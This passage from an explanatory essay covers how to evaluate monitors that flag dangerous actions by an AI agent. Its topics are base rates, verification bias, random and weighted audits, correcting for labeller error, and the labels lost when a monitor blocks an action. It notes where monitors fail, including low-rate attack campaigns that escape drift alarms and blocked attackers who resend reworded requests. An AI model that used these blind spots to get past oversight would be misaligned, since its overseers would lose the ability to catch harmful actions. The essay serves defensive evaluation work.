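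The paper also analyses a model's predictions of hospital deaths. The model had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. At equal base rates, the model was consistently less accurate for African American patients. The public data included too few African American patients to support a general conclusion. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* also states that its estimates can have high variance when the base rate changes and errors have unequal costs.

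For a monitor, the base rate may be the least certain number. Suppose an evaluator measures a TPR of 60% for B on constructed attacks and an FPR of 1.4% on ordinary traffic. At a cost ratio of 15%, acting on B's flags is then worthwhile only if more than about 1 action in 240 is dangerous. More test attacks would make the TPR estimate more precise, but they can't show whether dangerous actions are that common in real traffic.

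### The misses nobody counts

Real traffic has the right base rate, but people mostly label the cases that the monitor escalates. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of a classifier that identifies job advertisements for remote work. The auditors drew 1,000 advertisements at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged. Nine of the 26, about a third, were wrong, yet the false-positive rate was only 0.9%. The auditors didn't read the other 974, so they couldn't measure how many advertisements for remote work the classifier had missed.

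If the overseers of the invented agent check only B's 200 flagged actions, they find 60 dangerous ones but none of the ones B missed. B's TPR then appears to be 100% instead of 60%, and its loss at a 15% threshold appears to be 0.0021 instead of 0.0055. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

The bias also favours the monitor already installed. Suppose B missed 10 of the 25 dangerous actions that D flags. An evaluator who used B's logs and treated unchecked actions as safe would count those 10 catches as false alarms by D.

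Counting alerts doesn't reveal the problem because harmful content that gets past a classifier doesn't change its block count, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They train a probe to estimate the chance that each of the classifier's verdicts is wrong, then average those estimates to get an error rate without new labels. This works only while the probe is calibrated to current traffic. In their tests, the system detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but the median campaign made up 11.5% of traffic when the alarm went off. A campaign that made up 1 request in 1,000 would be much harder to detect.

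### Random audits

To count misses without that assumption, the team has to check a random sample of the cases the monitor let through. If it audits each of these cases with probability q, it counts each miss it finds as 1/q misses. Each actual miss then adds one to the estimate on average, with a variance of (1 − q) ÷ q, which is 999 when the team audits 1 case in 1,000.

B lets through 9,800 of the 10,000 actions, including 40 dangerous ones. If the team audits 1 in 1,000 of the actions B lets through, it will check about ten. About 96% of the time it will find no misses and estimate zero. Most of the rest of the time it will find one and estimate 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is √(40 × 999), or about 200, when the true number is 40.

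With a million actions, B would miss 4,000 dangerous ones, and the team would audit about 980 of the actions B let through. The team would expect to find four misses, which would give an estimate of 4,000 misses in total with a standard error of 2,000. If it found one, it would estimate B's TPR at 86%, and if it found eight, at 43%. Chance could easily produce either result.

The team can estimate the number of misses more precisely by auditing suspicious actions more often, as long as every action has some chance of selection and the weights reflect those chances. Suppose a second monitor picks out 80,000 of the 980,000 unflagged actions, and these include 3,000 of the 4,000 misses. Splitting the 980 audits equally between this group and the rest lowers the standard error of the estimate from 2,000 misses to about 1,500. Random sampling from the whole pool would need about 1,700 audits to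 reach the same precision.

Pinterest uses this method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that sampling by risk score as well as by number of views raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But concentrating the sample much more heavily on high scores made the interval almost three times as wide as with the moderate version, because a violation with a low score was then very unlikely to enter the sample and had a very large weight when it did.

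Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use spot checks to adjust the review threshold itself. Their basic method reviews every case whose confidence score is below a cut-off, and a random share γ of the others. It raises or lowers the cut-off according to the errors it finds, weighted by 1/γ if they came from a spot check. The share of errors that escape review then stays within

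(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ (total number of errors)

of the target, where η is the size of the adjustments. When the team spot-checks 1 case in 1,000, this guarantees a margin of five percentage points only after more than 20,000 errors. At a base rate of 1%, that takes over two million actions. Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on unsafe replies from language models and mostly came close to the target, but 21% to 30% of those replies were unsafe.

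They also assume that auditors are always right. When dangers are rare, even a few mistaken labels matter. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller who wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content will produce about as many false violations as there are real ones. In the audit of B, each such mistake would add 1,000 misses that never happened.

An evaluator can correct for known labelling errors. If the labeller catches a share r of dangerous cases and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

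true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

A language model can therefore serve as a cheap auditor. Suppose it checks all 980,000 unflagged actions, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%. If people had measured f on 10,000 safe actions and r on 100 of the monitor's misses, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 370 instead of 2,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly combines a large machine-labelled set with a small human-labelled one, and sets a stricter pass mark to allow for uncertainty about the machine's errors. The value of r has to be measured on the monitor's misses, because an auditor that resembles the monitor may overlook the same attacks.

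### Outcomes that intervention prevents

Auditors can at least examine a case that went through. A stopped action leaves no harm to confirm the alarm, like the flood warning that emptied the town. If an evaluator labels actions by whether harm occurred, B's 60 catches become false alarms and only its 40 misses count as dangerous. At a threshold of 15%, its recorded loss is

0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.004 = 0.0064.

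Without a monitor, the loss would appear to be only 0.0034, because the 60 prevented incidents are missing from the records. Under the correct labels, the loss is 0.0055 with B and 0.0085 without a monitor. Retraining B on the faulty labels would teach it to give low scores to the actions it had correctly stopped.

The way to get the missing labels depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only sends an action to a reviewer, the reviewer can record whether it was dangerous before deciding what to do. If the software blocks the action, engineers can run the command in an isolated copy of the system and see what it does. They can do this for a random sample of blocked actions instead of all of them. Replaying 50 of B's 200 flagged actions, chosen at random, would give an estimate of about 60 dangerous ones, with a standard error of 11. False alarms are much easier to measure than misses because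 few actions are flagged and a large share of those are dangerous.

A team can also record a new monitor's scores for a while without acting on them. This shows what happens after the actions the monitor would have stopped, though the team still needs its existing safeguards, which also hide some outcomes. For minor harms, the team could let a small random share of flagged actions proceed and weight the results as in an audit. That would be too dangerous for actions that might wipe a database or help someone build a weapon.

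None of these methods fully captures how an intervention changes later behaviour. Gibbs and colleagues assume, for one of their guarantees, that auditing a case never increases the number of later errors. This assumption is reasonable if the system learns from corrections, but it fails if an attacker whose request is blocked sends ten reworded versions. The block then changes the base rate and the kinds of attack the monitor has to detect.
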